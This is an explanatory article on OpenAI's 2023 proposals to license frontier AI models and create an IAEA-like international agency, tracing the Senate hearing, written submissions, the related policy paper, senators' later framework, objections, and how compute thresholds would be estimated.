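# What OpenAI proposed in 2023: licences for frontier AI models and an international agency for superintelligence

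## The 2023 documents and the terms they use

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In the first half of 2023, its leaders asked governments to regulate the most capable AI models, including those OpenAI was building. They proposed requiring developers of these models to get a licence, test the models for dangerous abilities and let outside experts check the results. Smaller developers would be exempt from most of these requirements. For systems far more capable than those of 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

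OpenAI set out its scheme in a February blog post, a Senate hearing in May, another post six days after the hearing, and two written submissions in June, and no single text contains all of it. The texts differ in wording and in the systems they cover. They also differ in how far they commit the company, because some are carefully prepared statements and others are answers that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave on the spot.

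### OpenAI in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, its most advanced large language model at the time, in March 2023. A large language model learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, and can then write, summarise and program. Customers used GPT-4 through a subscription or an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft kept the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

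OpenAI had an unusual legal structure, which Altman (2023) described in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. A nonprofit charity fully controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Binding commitments capped what investors and employees could earn, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Most directors were independent, and those directors held no shares. Microsoft had invested in 2019 and 2021 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. It also supplied supercomputers but had no seat on the board. The structure also reserved for the nonprofit any artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.

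Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, described OpenAI less favourably. He told the senators that it had started out promising to work free of any need for financial return, and that seven years later it was "largely beholden to Microsoft". On either account, OpenAI was an incumbent, meaning a developer already at the frontier of the technology. The same rules would have applied to entrants, the developers trying to reach that frontier or to compete from below it.

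### Altman's posts of 2015

Altman had asked for regulation before OpenAI existed. In early 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up incubator, he wrote two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he described its development as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The post is about human extinction caused by a machine that needs our resources for some other goal, but when Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted that line to Altman at the 2023 hearing, he suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs.

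A week later, Altman proposed a remedy in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, writing that "the US government, and all other governments, should regulate the development of SMI." VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* put that sentence at the top of its coverage the same day. Under Altman's proposal, companies would not have to disclose their methods, but they would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past "a certain checkpoint", the rules might require that development take place only on computers with no network connection, that a human approve each round of self-improvement, and that third parties review parts of the software. Groups that complied would receive research money. Altman admitted that the list was not nearly specific enough.

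Some of Altman's 2015 ideas returned in 2023: the trigger point, the outside checks, the new agency and the worry about slowing innovation. The reason for the agency had changed, however. In 2015 he wrote, "We'd need a new agency to do this," because the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community". He wanted each government to pass similar rules of its own, and did not mention licences or an international body. He also doubted that "a little bit of regulation" could make American companies lose their lead. By 2023 he was less sure. When a senator asked him about the perils of a new agency, he first said that it might slow American industry while China or somebody else moved faster.

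### The documents in order

The first of the 2023 documents is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote and the company published on 24 February, about three weeks before GPT-4 came out. Most of the post concerns OpenAI's own plans, and it does not propose licences. Near the end, it suggests independent audits before a new system's release and government "insight about training runs above a certain scale". It also suggests that "at some point" there should perhaps be outside review before training starts and an agreed limit on the growth of computing power.

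On 16 May Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The hearing was the first of several that Blumenthal said would help to "write the rules of AI". He opened it by playing a software clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified under oath, and senators questioned them in seven-minute rounds for most of three hours. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But the companies wanted different things. Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology, and told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think AI needed its own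 agency.

There are two texts from that morning's hearing. The first is Altman's written testimony, in which he asks the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" (in his spoken opening he said "licensing and testing requirements"). OpenAI's website dates the testimony 22 June, but it refers to a White House meeting "earlier this month" and plainly dates from May. The second is the record of what Altman said aloud. The version to quote is the official one, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, put a version online on the day of the hearing, but labelled it a rush transcript and told readers to check quotations against the video.

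Six days later, on 22 May, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post looks further ahead than the testimony. It defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI" and says it is conceivable that within ten years AI will exceed expert skill in most fields. It contains the fullest version of the IAEA comparison and raises the possibility of a yearly limit on the growth of capability. It presents all of this as "initial thinking".

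The two submissions date from June. In April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had asked for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 replies, including OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), dated 12 June. On 22 June, Altman sent the Senate written answers to the follow-up questions senators had asked him as a witness. In these answers, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models.

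*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper published in July, covers many of the same ideas in more detail than any of OpenAI's own texts. Four of its 24 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, helped set the paper's direction. The other 20 came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and rival companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

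### Which texts speak for the company

The NTIA comment is the document that can most safely be read as OpenAI's position. The company is its only named author, it answers a formal request from a government agency, and it uses "we support" where the blog posts use "may be important". The answers for the record are nearly as authoritative. They were issued in Altman's name as chief executive, five weeks after the hearing, and they reuse whole sentences from the NTIA comment. The differences between the two are small. Altman left out the comment's suggestion that governments might also license companies that provide computing power, and he added two open questions: how to define the models in scope, and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. The written testimony belongs in the same group because it is a prepared statement on the company's behalf, although it only asks the government to "consider"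 its proposals.

The status of the two blog posts is less certain. They appeared on OpenAI's website and use "we" throughout, so they are more than private opinion. But they are exploratory, and nobody had asked for a text that a legislator could use.

Altman's oral answers need the most care, because some of the proposals came from senators and he only agreed to them. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether Altman agreed that AI tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. The February post had not called for licences, and the first of the 2023 documents to mention one is the written testimony for that hearing. Graham then suggested an agency and a power to revoke licences, and Altman agreed to both. Senator Peter Welch later made the nuclear comparison again, adding independent testing, and Altman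 called it "a great analogy". These answers show that he didn't object to the ideas, but they are poor evidence of what OpenAI would have drafted itself.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman listed a new licensing agency, a set of safety standards with tests that a model must pass, and independent audits. This is the most complete version of the domestic scheme in the hearing, and the wording is Altman's own, although Graham had raised the agency first. Altman qualified other replies. He explained to Senator Mazie Hirono why "I personally think we need such a scheme". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should trigger a licence, Altman wanted to send a considered reply later, and gave examples only after Ossoff reminded him, "You're not making law."

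A new national agency was perhaps the most memorable idea of the day, but it does not appear in any of the three written submissions that OpenAI or Altman made to the US government that spring.

*Frontier AI Regulation* does not commit OpenAI to anything. According to an author note, being listed on the paper does not imply that a person's employer endorses it or that the person agrees with every claim. The paper is still a useful guide to how people inside the company thought such rules could work. Leung and a third OpenAI co-author, Miles Brundage, also appear in the acknowledgments of the superintelligence post.

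### The terms

OpenAI's documents often mention licences and registration together, and the two are easy to confuse. An AI developer with a duty to register would have to tell an authority about a model or a planned training run but would not need permission to proceed, just as parents must register a birth but don't need the registrar's permission to have the child. If the developer needed a licence, it would have to wait for the authority's approval, which could be refused or later withdrawn, much as a driver must pass a test and can lose their licence for dangerous driving.

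In an independent audit, experts who work for neither the developer nor the regulator check a model or its developer against some standard. They might check the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (a learned number) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would then take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A rule may apply only to models above a certain level of training compute, called a compute threshold, or above a certain level of ability as shown by tests, called a capability threshold.

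A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as any before it, but the vocabulary was less settled in 2023. OpenAI's June submissions use the term "highly capable foundation models". A foundation model learns from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of their proposed safeguards apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and they concede that the definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. In the 2023 texts, "open source" generally refers to what people now call open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

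The table shows where each proposal appears. A dash means that the document does not make it.

| Document (2023) | Licence | Registration or monitoring | Tests or audits | International body | Limit on pace | Lighter rules for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February post | – | Government insight into large training runs | Audits before release | – | On growth of compute | – |
| Altman, written testimony | Yes, or registration | Yes, or a licence | Internal and external tests | Oversight mechanisms, for study | – | Only through the threshold |
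| Senate Judiciary Committee, Altman's oral answers | Yes, from a new agency | – | Both | Yes, with the IAEA as precedent | – | Yes |
| OpenAI, superintelligence post | Implied above a threshold | Tracking of compute and energy use | Both | Yes | On growth of capability | Yes |
| OpenAI, comment to NTIA | Yes | Yes | Risk assessments; outside checks an open question | – | – | Careful scoping, to protect competition |
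| Altman, answers for the record | Yes | Yes | Risk assessments | – | – | An open question |

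## The licence and the agency that would issue it

Altman worded his licensing proposal differently almost every time he made it. These seemingly small differences determine whether a developer would need permission to build a model, and whether Congress would have to create a new body to grant that permission.

| Text (2023) | Request | What the rule would cover | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
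| Written testimony, May | Government "should consider" licensing or registration, with incentives to comply | Development and release of models above a capability threshold | The US government; no body named |
| Spoken opening, 16 May | Government "might consider" licensing and testing | Development and release of models above a capability threshold | The US government; no body named |
| Answer to Kennedy, 16 May | A new body that issues licences and can revoke them | "any effort" beyond a set level of capability | The new agency |
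| Comment to NTIA, 12 June | "We support" registration and licensing | Future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe | No body named |
| Answers for the record, 22 June | "we support" registration, disclosure and licensing | Future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe | No body named |

In his written testimony, Altman asked for licensing or registration, so Congress could have met the request in full by setting up a register, and no developer would have had to wait for approval. He left registration out of his spoken opening. In his June answers to the senators, he asked for registration, disclosure and licensing together, which was the firmest version he put in writing to the Senate. But by then he was asking for a licence only for future generations of models, and he no longer mentioned an agency.

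### An agency in the spoken answers only

Marcus was the first witness to propose an agency. When Durbin asked which part of government could respond to AI, Marcus said the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation because the risks were numerous and the technical information was hard to keep up with. Altman said he wanted to "echo support" but went on to talk about an international body.

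Graham then asked directly about a domestic agency. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he argued that consumers can be protected from a dangerous product by statutes, lawsuits and agencies. He said that no statute covered AI tools and that Congress had already shielded social media companies from many lawsuits. His model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he wanted the agency to be able to revoke licences because a company has more reason to behave when a regulator can put it out of business. Altman agreed to all of it. Montgomery was much less enthusiastic. She thought "some" AI tools might need a licence and wanted to build on existing regulators, although she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency too.

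Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that covered so vast a technology, and asked whether the witnesses had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. Altman did not choose between them, and began with a rule that companies should label AI-generated images. Hirono pointed out that Congress did not need "an entire licensing scheme" for that. He agreed, and said that the licence was for systems approaching AGI, which might take a long time to arrive, and not for what models could do in 2023.

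Under the licensing Altman described to Hirono, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 would have needed a licence. Graham had earlier asked him whether "these tools you're creating" should need one, and Altman's "yes", quoted alone, wrongly suggests that he wanted the government to license ChatGPT.

Even so, the agency proposal quickly became associated with Altman. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that Altman and Marcus had argued that only a "nimble agency" of experts could deal with the problems the senators raised. Altman's support is less firm in the official record. The word "nimble" came from Graham and Marcus, and near the end of the hearing Altman spoke to Booker of "whatever new agencies may or may not happen". Senators were keener on the idea. Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency, and two days after the hearing Welch and Senator Michael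 Bennet reintroduced a bill to create a regulator for digital platforms.

After the hearing, written questions from two senators gave Altman clear chances to repeat his request for an agency. Kennedy asked what Congress should consider when drafting AI legislation, and Durbin asked which "specific guardrails and/or regulations" he supported. Altman sent both senators the same answer, word for word, and it did not mention an agency. It began with the laws that already applied to AI and the work under way to adapt them in medicine, education and employment. OpenAI had taken a similar line in its NTIA comment, which called such sector-specific efforts a critical part of holding AI developers to account. This position is closer to Montgomery's testimony than to Altman's own. Altman may have regarded the choice of agency as a detail for Congress, or the company may have had second thoughts, but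 nothing he or OpenAI wrote that June settles which.

### How the licence would have worked

A reader can piece together much of the licensing procedure from the testimony, the hearing and the June papers, but nobody at OpenAI wrote it down in full.

A developer would begin by registering. In the NTIA comment, OpenAI suggested that developers might have to disclose and register any training process that they expect to produce a highly capable foundation model. The government would therefore learn about a model before it existed. Registration was meant to show policymakers where the technology was heading so that they could write better rules. OpenAI did not suggest that an official could stop a training run because of what the developer had registered. It insisted that the government keep the information secure. A list of the country's most advanced training runs would interest foreign intelligence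 services. Anderljung and colleagues suggest collecting only what is clearly necessary, setting rules on how long to keep it, and letting few officials see it.

The developer would then apply for the licence, but the descriptions of what it would permit differ. In the written testimony it covers both development and release. In the NTIA comment it is a licence "to create" a model. In the answer to Kennedy it covers "any effort", which could mean one training run, a research project or a whole company. Anderljung and colleagues note that an authority could license either the activity or the organisation that carries it out. The choice matters most when something goes wrong. Withdrawing a licence for a single model, like withdrawing approval for a drug, removes one product, whereas withdrawing a developer's licence, like withdrawing a bank's, can close the business, which is what Graham had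 in mind.

An application to develop a model would also be harder to judge than an application to release one, because the authority cannot test a model that has not been trained. It would have to rely on other grounds, such as the developer's security, its plans for testing during development, and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. Altman seemed to want checks at this early stage. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in development, Altman answered that what mattered was safety standards that a model must pass "before training", but he did not explain what a model could pass at that point.

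Altman testified that the government should consider "facilitating multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of experts and organisations would write and regularly update the safety standards, evaluation requirements, disclosure practices and methods of outside validation. The advantage is that Congress would not need to pass a new law each time the technology changed. But Altman did not say who would sit on such a body or who would decide when its members disagreed. Companies like OpenAI would presumably take part, and would then help to write the conditions of their own licences. Anderljung and colleagues are a little more specific about membership, and would include at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. Developers would try out safety practices first, and the successful ones would become voluntary standards and eventually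 legal requirements.

The licensee's duties are the most consistent part of the scheme. In May Altman wanted developers of the most powerful models to test them internally and externally before release and to publish the results. In June he and OpenAI wrote that licensees "could be required" to assess risks before deployment and to adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards. By its own account, OpenAI already did most of this. It had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4, brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, published a long document on the risks, and kept the model's weights within OpenAI and Microsoft. A licence would have added few new kinds of work for OpenAI, but it would have let an outside authority decide whether that work was good enough.

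In his spoken answers to Graham and Kennedy, Altman also agreed that an authority could take the licence away, but none of the written submissions mentions revocation. He did not say what would then happen to a model that millions of people were already using. A company that runs its model on its own servers could switch it off, but a developer that had released the weights for anyone to download could not get them back.

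In a single sentence of the NTIA comment, OpenAI proposed that governments could also license the companies that provide computing power, as a further means of enforcement. It did not explain how this would work. The idea is presumably that a frontier training run needs a very large data centre, whose owner would refuse to host an unlicensed developer for fear of losing its own licence. There are far fewer such data centres than possible developers, so they would be easier to watch.

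### What the proposals leave out

Altman's proposal lacked details that a legislator would need to write it into law. The only penalty he discussed was losing the licence, which would not deter a developer who never applied for one. He mentioned incentives for compliance but did not say whether they would be grants, government contracts, protection from lawsuits or something else. He also did not say whether Congress or the licensees would pay for the licensing authority.

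He also proposed no appeal for developers who were refused a licence and no deadline for decisions. Deadlines matter more here than in most industries. If the authority took two years over an application, rivals abroad would have overtaken the model by then, so the delay would in practice be a refusal. But a thirty-day deadline might force the authority to approve models it had barely examined.

The agency's legal authority is equally unclear. Congress would have to give some body the power to refuse permission for a piece of software, and decide whether that power covered models trained abroad but used by Americans. Altman and OpenAI also left the burden of proof unclear. Marcus wanted developers to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, as drug companies must do for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Altman spoke of tests that a model would have to pass. The two approaches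 could lead to different decisions about a model that passes every known test but still gives people good reason to worry.

Some of these omissions are excusable, since nobody expects a witness to bring a finished bill, and Altman acknowledged in June that the design of both registration and licensing left "many open questions". But the missing details determine how strict a licence is in practice. With generous deadlines, light penalties and a small staff, the scheme Altman described to Kennedy could have been little more than a register.

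### The fullest design with OpenAI co-authors

Anderljung and colleagues fill several of these gaps in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They describe three ways for a government to make developers follow safety standards. They think the mildest, self-regulation with voluntary certificates for companies that comply, would help but would probably not be enough.

A stricter option is to make the standards compulsory and let a supervisory authority punish developers who break them. It could publish the names of offenders, fine them, or bar them from the market. The paper's example of an egregious case is a company that repeatedly releases models that significantly help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage, and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. To find such cases, the authority might need powers to demand information, inspect sites and require audits, and companies might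 have to report serious accidents. None of this requires a licence, but the authority would act only after a developer had broken the standards.

The paper's preventive option is a licence. In the basic version, a developer must show that a new frontier model meets the safety standards before offering it to the public, as a drug company must before selling a drug. The paper gives several reasons why this might come too late. Thieves could steal a model, or an employee could leak it, before release. Developers often use a model internally and show it to paid testers well before launch, so the line between development and deployment is blurred. A developer might also never release a model, but sell inventions made with it.

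For these reasons the authors consider a second licence, for development. To get it, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting a new training run. They concede that governments less often require permission at this stage, but they cite precedents. In the United States, anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under restrictions. Most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

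The paper also sketches how a risk assessment might determine what a developer may do with a model. If the assessment finds no severe risk, no extra restrictions apply. If it is inconclusive, the developer might have to keep the weights away from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely for a period, perhaps twelve months. If only some uses are dangerous, the developer would add safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or limiting how they can retrain the model. If the risk is severe and the developer cannot reduce it with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. Developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a released model.

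The paper is more cautious about licensing than Altman was at the hearing. Altman put a licensing agency first on his list for Kennedy, while the paper lists licensing last among three options and calls it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Altman asked for licences covering both development and release, whereas the paper would start with deployment and "potentially" add development. It also takes no position on whether a new or an existing agency should do the work, though Altman endorsed a new one. It recommends that governments invest in standards and testing methods first, because premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. It also warns that licensing the models of the day could place an excessive burden on developers, which is roughly what Altman told Hirono.

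Their caution could mean that licensing comes too late. One of the paper's main arguments is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning as models grow. If so, the evidence that would justify a licence may not exist until someone has trained the model that the licence was supposed to govern. The authors acknowledge this problem and say it is difficult to know how long to wait, but they think regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to regulate, even before anyone has proof.

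### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, the two senators who led the May hearing released a framework for legislation based on the idea. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five parts: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

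The framework keeps the licence and the independent body from the hearing but applies them much more widely than OpenAI had wanted. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes the scope as "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Altman had wanted a licence for models more capable than any yet shown to be safe, whereas the senators' example was a product OpenAI was already selling. A facial recognition system may be far less capable than GPT-4, but it is covered because of how people use it. That part of the framework draws more on Montgomery's argument for regulating uses than on Altman's proposals.

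The framework also blurs the difference between registration and licensing. The senators called the scheme a licensing regime, but Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) summarises the duty as one to "register with an independent oversight body". The conditions suggest that the senators meant more than a register. They include compulsory risk management and compliance with the body's audits, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals. AGORA, using a copy collected in September 2024, still listed the framework as a proposal.

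### Four objections

Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, supported licensing but warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and "you guys will run circles around them" if it did not provide money and, above all, scientific expertise. For every success in government regulation, he said, one could think of five failures. His warning also applies to Montgomery's alternative of relying on existing regulators. She agreed with Senator Chris Coons that those bodies were short of resources and legal powers.

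Altman only partly answered the concern about expertise. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, he offered to send recommendations, which would have meant OpenAI suggesting names for its own regulator. He made a better point to Booker, that only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so there are fewer to monitor. An agency that licensed only those companies might manage with a small expert staff. The September framework would have lost much of that advantage by extending licensing to every high-risk use. Anderljung and colleagues say regulators need enough expertise before strict enforcement begins, and doubt that the existing US programme for placing technologists with members of Congress will provide it.

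Hawley thought that the agency would fail for a different reason. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he saw a century of evidence for it. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. Marcus had already warned Welch of a version in which an agency achieves little and burdens small companies so much that only large ones can comply. Altman did not answer Hawley on this point. Anderljung and colleagues suggest involving many interest groups in rulemaking, using independent experts, making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, and rotating staff between roles. These measures limit personal ties between regulators and companies, but they do less about the deeper cause, which is that the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Anderljung and colleagues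 describe capture as an ongoing risk.

Hawley's alternative was for Congress to create a federal right of action, which would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company, alone or as part of a class action. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI, but he agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that a case can take a decade or more, and that the law has gaps, for instance where someone spreads billions of pieces of misinformation and no single one does much harm. Hawley answered that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit would be enough to change a company's behaviour, even if the company never lost a case.

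Durbin followed up in writing, and Altman gave a fuller answer in June. He wanted the law to divide responsibility among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to the choices each controls. A court might ask whether the developer had set clear rules and reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had deliberately bypassed them. If liability were too strict, he argued, companies would restrict what their models could say and do, which would harm free speech and education. If it were too lax, companies would profit while society was harmed. The principle is reasonable, and it is also convenient for OpenAI, which had published usage rules and could cite them in court.

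The best argument for having a licence as well as lawsuits comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who want to regulate the development only of models that could do so much harm that remedies after the event "will be insufficient". A court can compensate someone who followed bad medical advice from a chatbot, but it can do little for the victims of an engineered pandemic, and no developer could afford the damages. Hawley's examples were mostly harms that courts can handle, such as false medical or election information, while Altman's reasons for a licence mostly concerned harms that they cannot. By September the senators had stopped treating licences and lawsuits as alternatives, and their framework provides for both enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits.

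Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, raise a more technical objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They examined whether the US government could carry out four popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing). They argue that such proposals often do not fit the harm they are meant to address, and that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict once regulators write them into rules. They also ask which part of government would enforce the rules, how to stop the scope from growing, and what standards officials would apply when experts have not agreed on any.

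Anderljung and colleagues, who defend licensing, accept that the field has no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. They also worry about "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually extend the list of abilities that count as dangerous. They propose developing the standards first and reserving licences for a narrow group of models. Their worry about scope was well founded. Altman asked in June for a licence for a few future models, and by September the two senators most interested in his idea had extended it to GPT-4 and facial recognition.

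OpenAI later retreated from the idea. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system of government approval before release, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

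## Which models would need a licence: compute and capability thresholds

Altman wanted most AI models to be exempt from licensing, so a law based on his proposal would have to define which models needed a licence. At the May hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff told him that any such law would need a section defining its scope and asked him to "take a stab at it".

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman described two ways to decide which models would need a licence. A compute threshold would be easiest, though he was not sure it was best. He said it would have to change and "could go up or down". He would prefer a threshold based on a list of capabilities that Congress would choose, which he thought would be harder to implement but more accurate.

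Pressed for examples, Altman named the ability to help create "novel biological agents" and the ability to persuade or manipulate people, or influence what they do or believe. The first is narrow enough that experts could design a test for it, but the second is very broad. A few minutes later, when Ossoff asked about children, Altman said of OpenAI's own kind of product that "these systems do have the capability to influence". Read literally, his persuasion test would have covered ChatGPT, which he had told Senator Hirono he did not want to license. A usable version would have to specify how persuasive a model must be, and compared with what.

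Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid an ability or only its harmful use. Altman said it should limit both what a released model can do and what it actually does. A model that could design a pathogen might therefore break the rules even if no one had asked it to design one.

Altman gave no number for the compute threshold and no cutoff for either ability, and OpenAI did not supply them later. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's superintelligence post referred to a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", which suggests that either measure could be used. In June Altman used a third formulation, models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. This compares each new model with earlier ones and doesn't specify an amount of compute or a list of abilities.

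### Estimating training compute

Of the three, a compute threshold is the simplest to turn into a number. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a developer can estimate the total from the number of parameters and training tokens, both of which it chooses before training starts. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the six operations cover a forward and a backward pass through the model. The forward pass predicts the next token and takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass calculates how each parameter should change and takes about four more.

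GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has about 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore roughly

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³. The calculation omits attention, a part of the model's computation that usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

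Someone who knows the hardware can also calculate the total by multiplying the speed of the chips by their number and the time they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Training GPT-3 would have taken about 1,700 of them a week at that speed, or longer in practice because chips rarely reach it.

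OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run. That is nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, though Epoch labels the estimate as low-precision. For some other models, Epoch has to estimate compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could not enforce a compute threshold using public information alone and would need figures from the developers or the owners of the data centres.

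The regulator would also have to say which operations count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten operations per parameter for each token the model writes in this way: two to write it, two to check it against a reference copy of the model, and six to learn from it. The choice seemed unimportant in 2024, when Heim and Koessler put later fine-tuning at about 1 per cent of pre-training compute in most cases and recommended counting only pre-training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. As developers use more compute in these later stages, the same model could fall below the threshold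 under one method and above it under the other.

### A fixed line and a moving line

These estimates help show how Altman's June formulation differs from an ordinary threshold. If Congress had set a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2023, it would have covered GPT-4 and every later model trained with as much compute, regardless of who trained it or how well people understood such models by then. As computing became cheaper, more developers would have had to apply for licences.

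Now suppose the threshold is set at the level of the most capable safe model, and that GPT-4 counts as safe. If compute stands in for capability, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁵. A rival who builds an equivalent of GPT-4 needs no licence, but Google needs one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch estimates at 5.0 × 10²⁵. Once Google has shown that Ultra is safe, the threshold rises to Ultra's level. The authority deals only with the few developers building the most capable models. The threshold would need some margin, however. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper successor to GPT-4, is 2.2 × 10²⁵, and nobody should need a licence because of a difference much smaller than the error in the estimates.

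A moving threshold suits Altman's stated purpose of licensing what came after GPT-4. But he did not say how to compare models with different strengths, such as a new model that is worse than GPT-4 at law but better at virology. He also did not say who must show that a model is safe, or to whom. If a developer's own tests are enough, OpenAI could raise the threshold for everyone by releasing a model and reporting that it had passed. If only the authority can decide, there is no threshold until it has examined its first model.

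It is also unclear why a model should escape scrutiny because an equally capable one is safe. GPT-4's safety depended partly on OpenAI training it to refuse dangerous requests and being able to monitor how customers used it. A model with the same abilities but none of those safeguards would still fall below the threshold. As Altman described it, the threshold could only rise, and he did not say what would happen if users discovered a year after release that a supposedly safe model could do something dangerous.

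The idea may have come from OpenAI's own procedures. In the same set of answers, Altman told Senator Kennedy that an internal safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to have "significantly greater and more novel capabilities" than those OpenAI had already released, often because they used much more compute. Models technically similar to released ones did not go to the board, although OpenAI might still test them. Such a loose rule can work inside a company, because the people who wrote it also apply it and can ask each other what it means. A law needs a test that a developer can apply before spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run, and that a court can apply afterwards.

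### Capability tests and the licence to develop

A capability threshold is poorly suited to a licence to develop, because it would have to rely on a forecast of what a model will be able to do once trained. A developer who underestimated the model would find out only after building, without a licence, something the law was meant to control. Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts "likely still highly unreliable" and point out that forecasters disagree widely.

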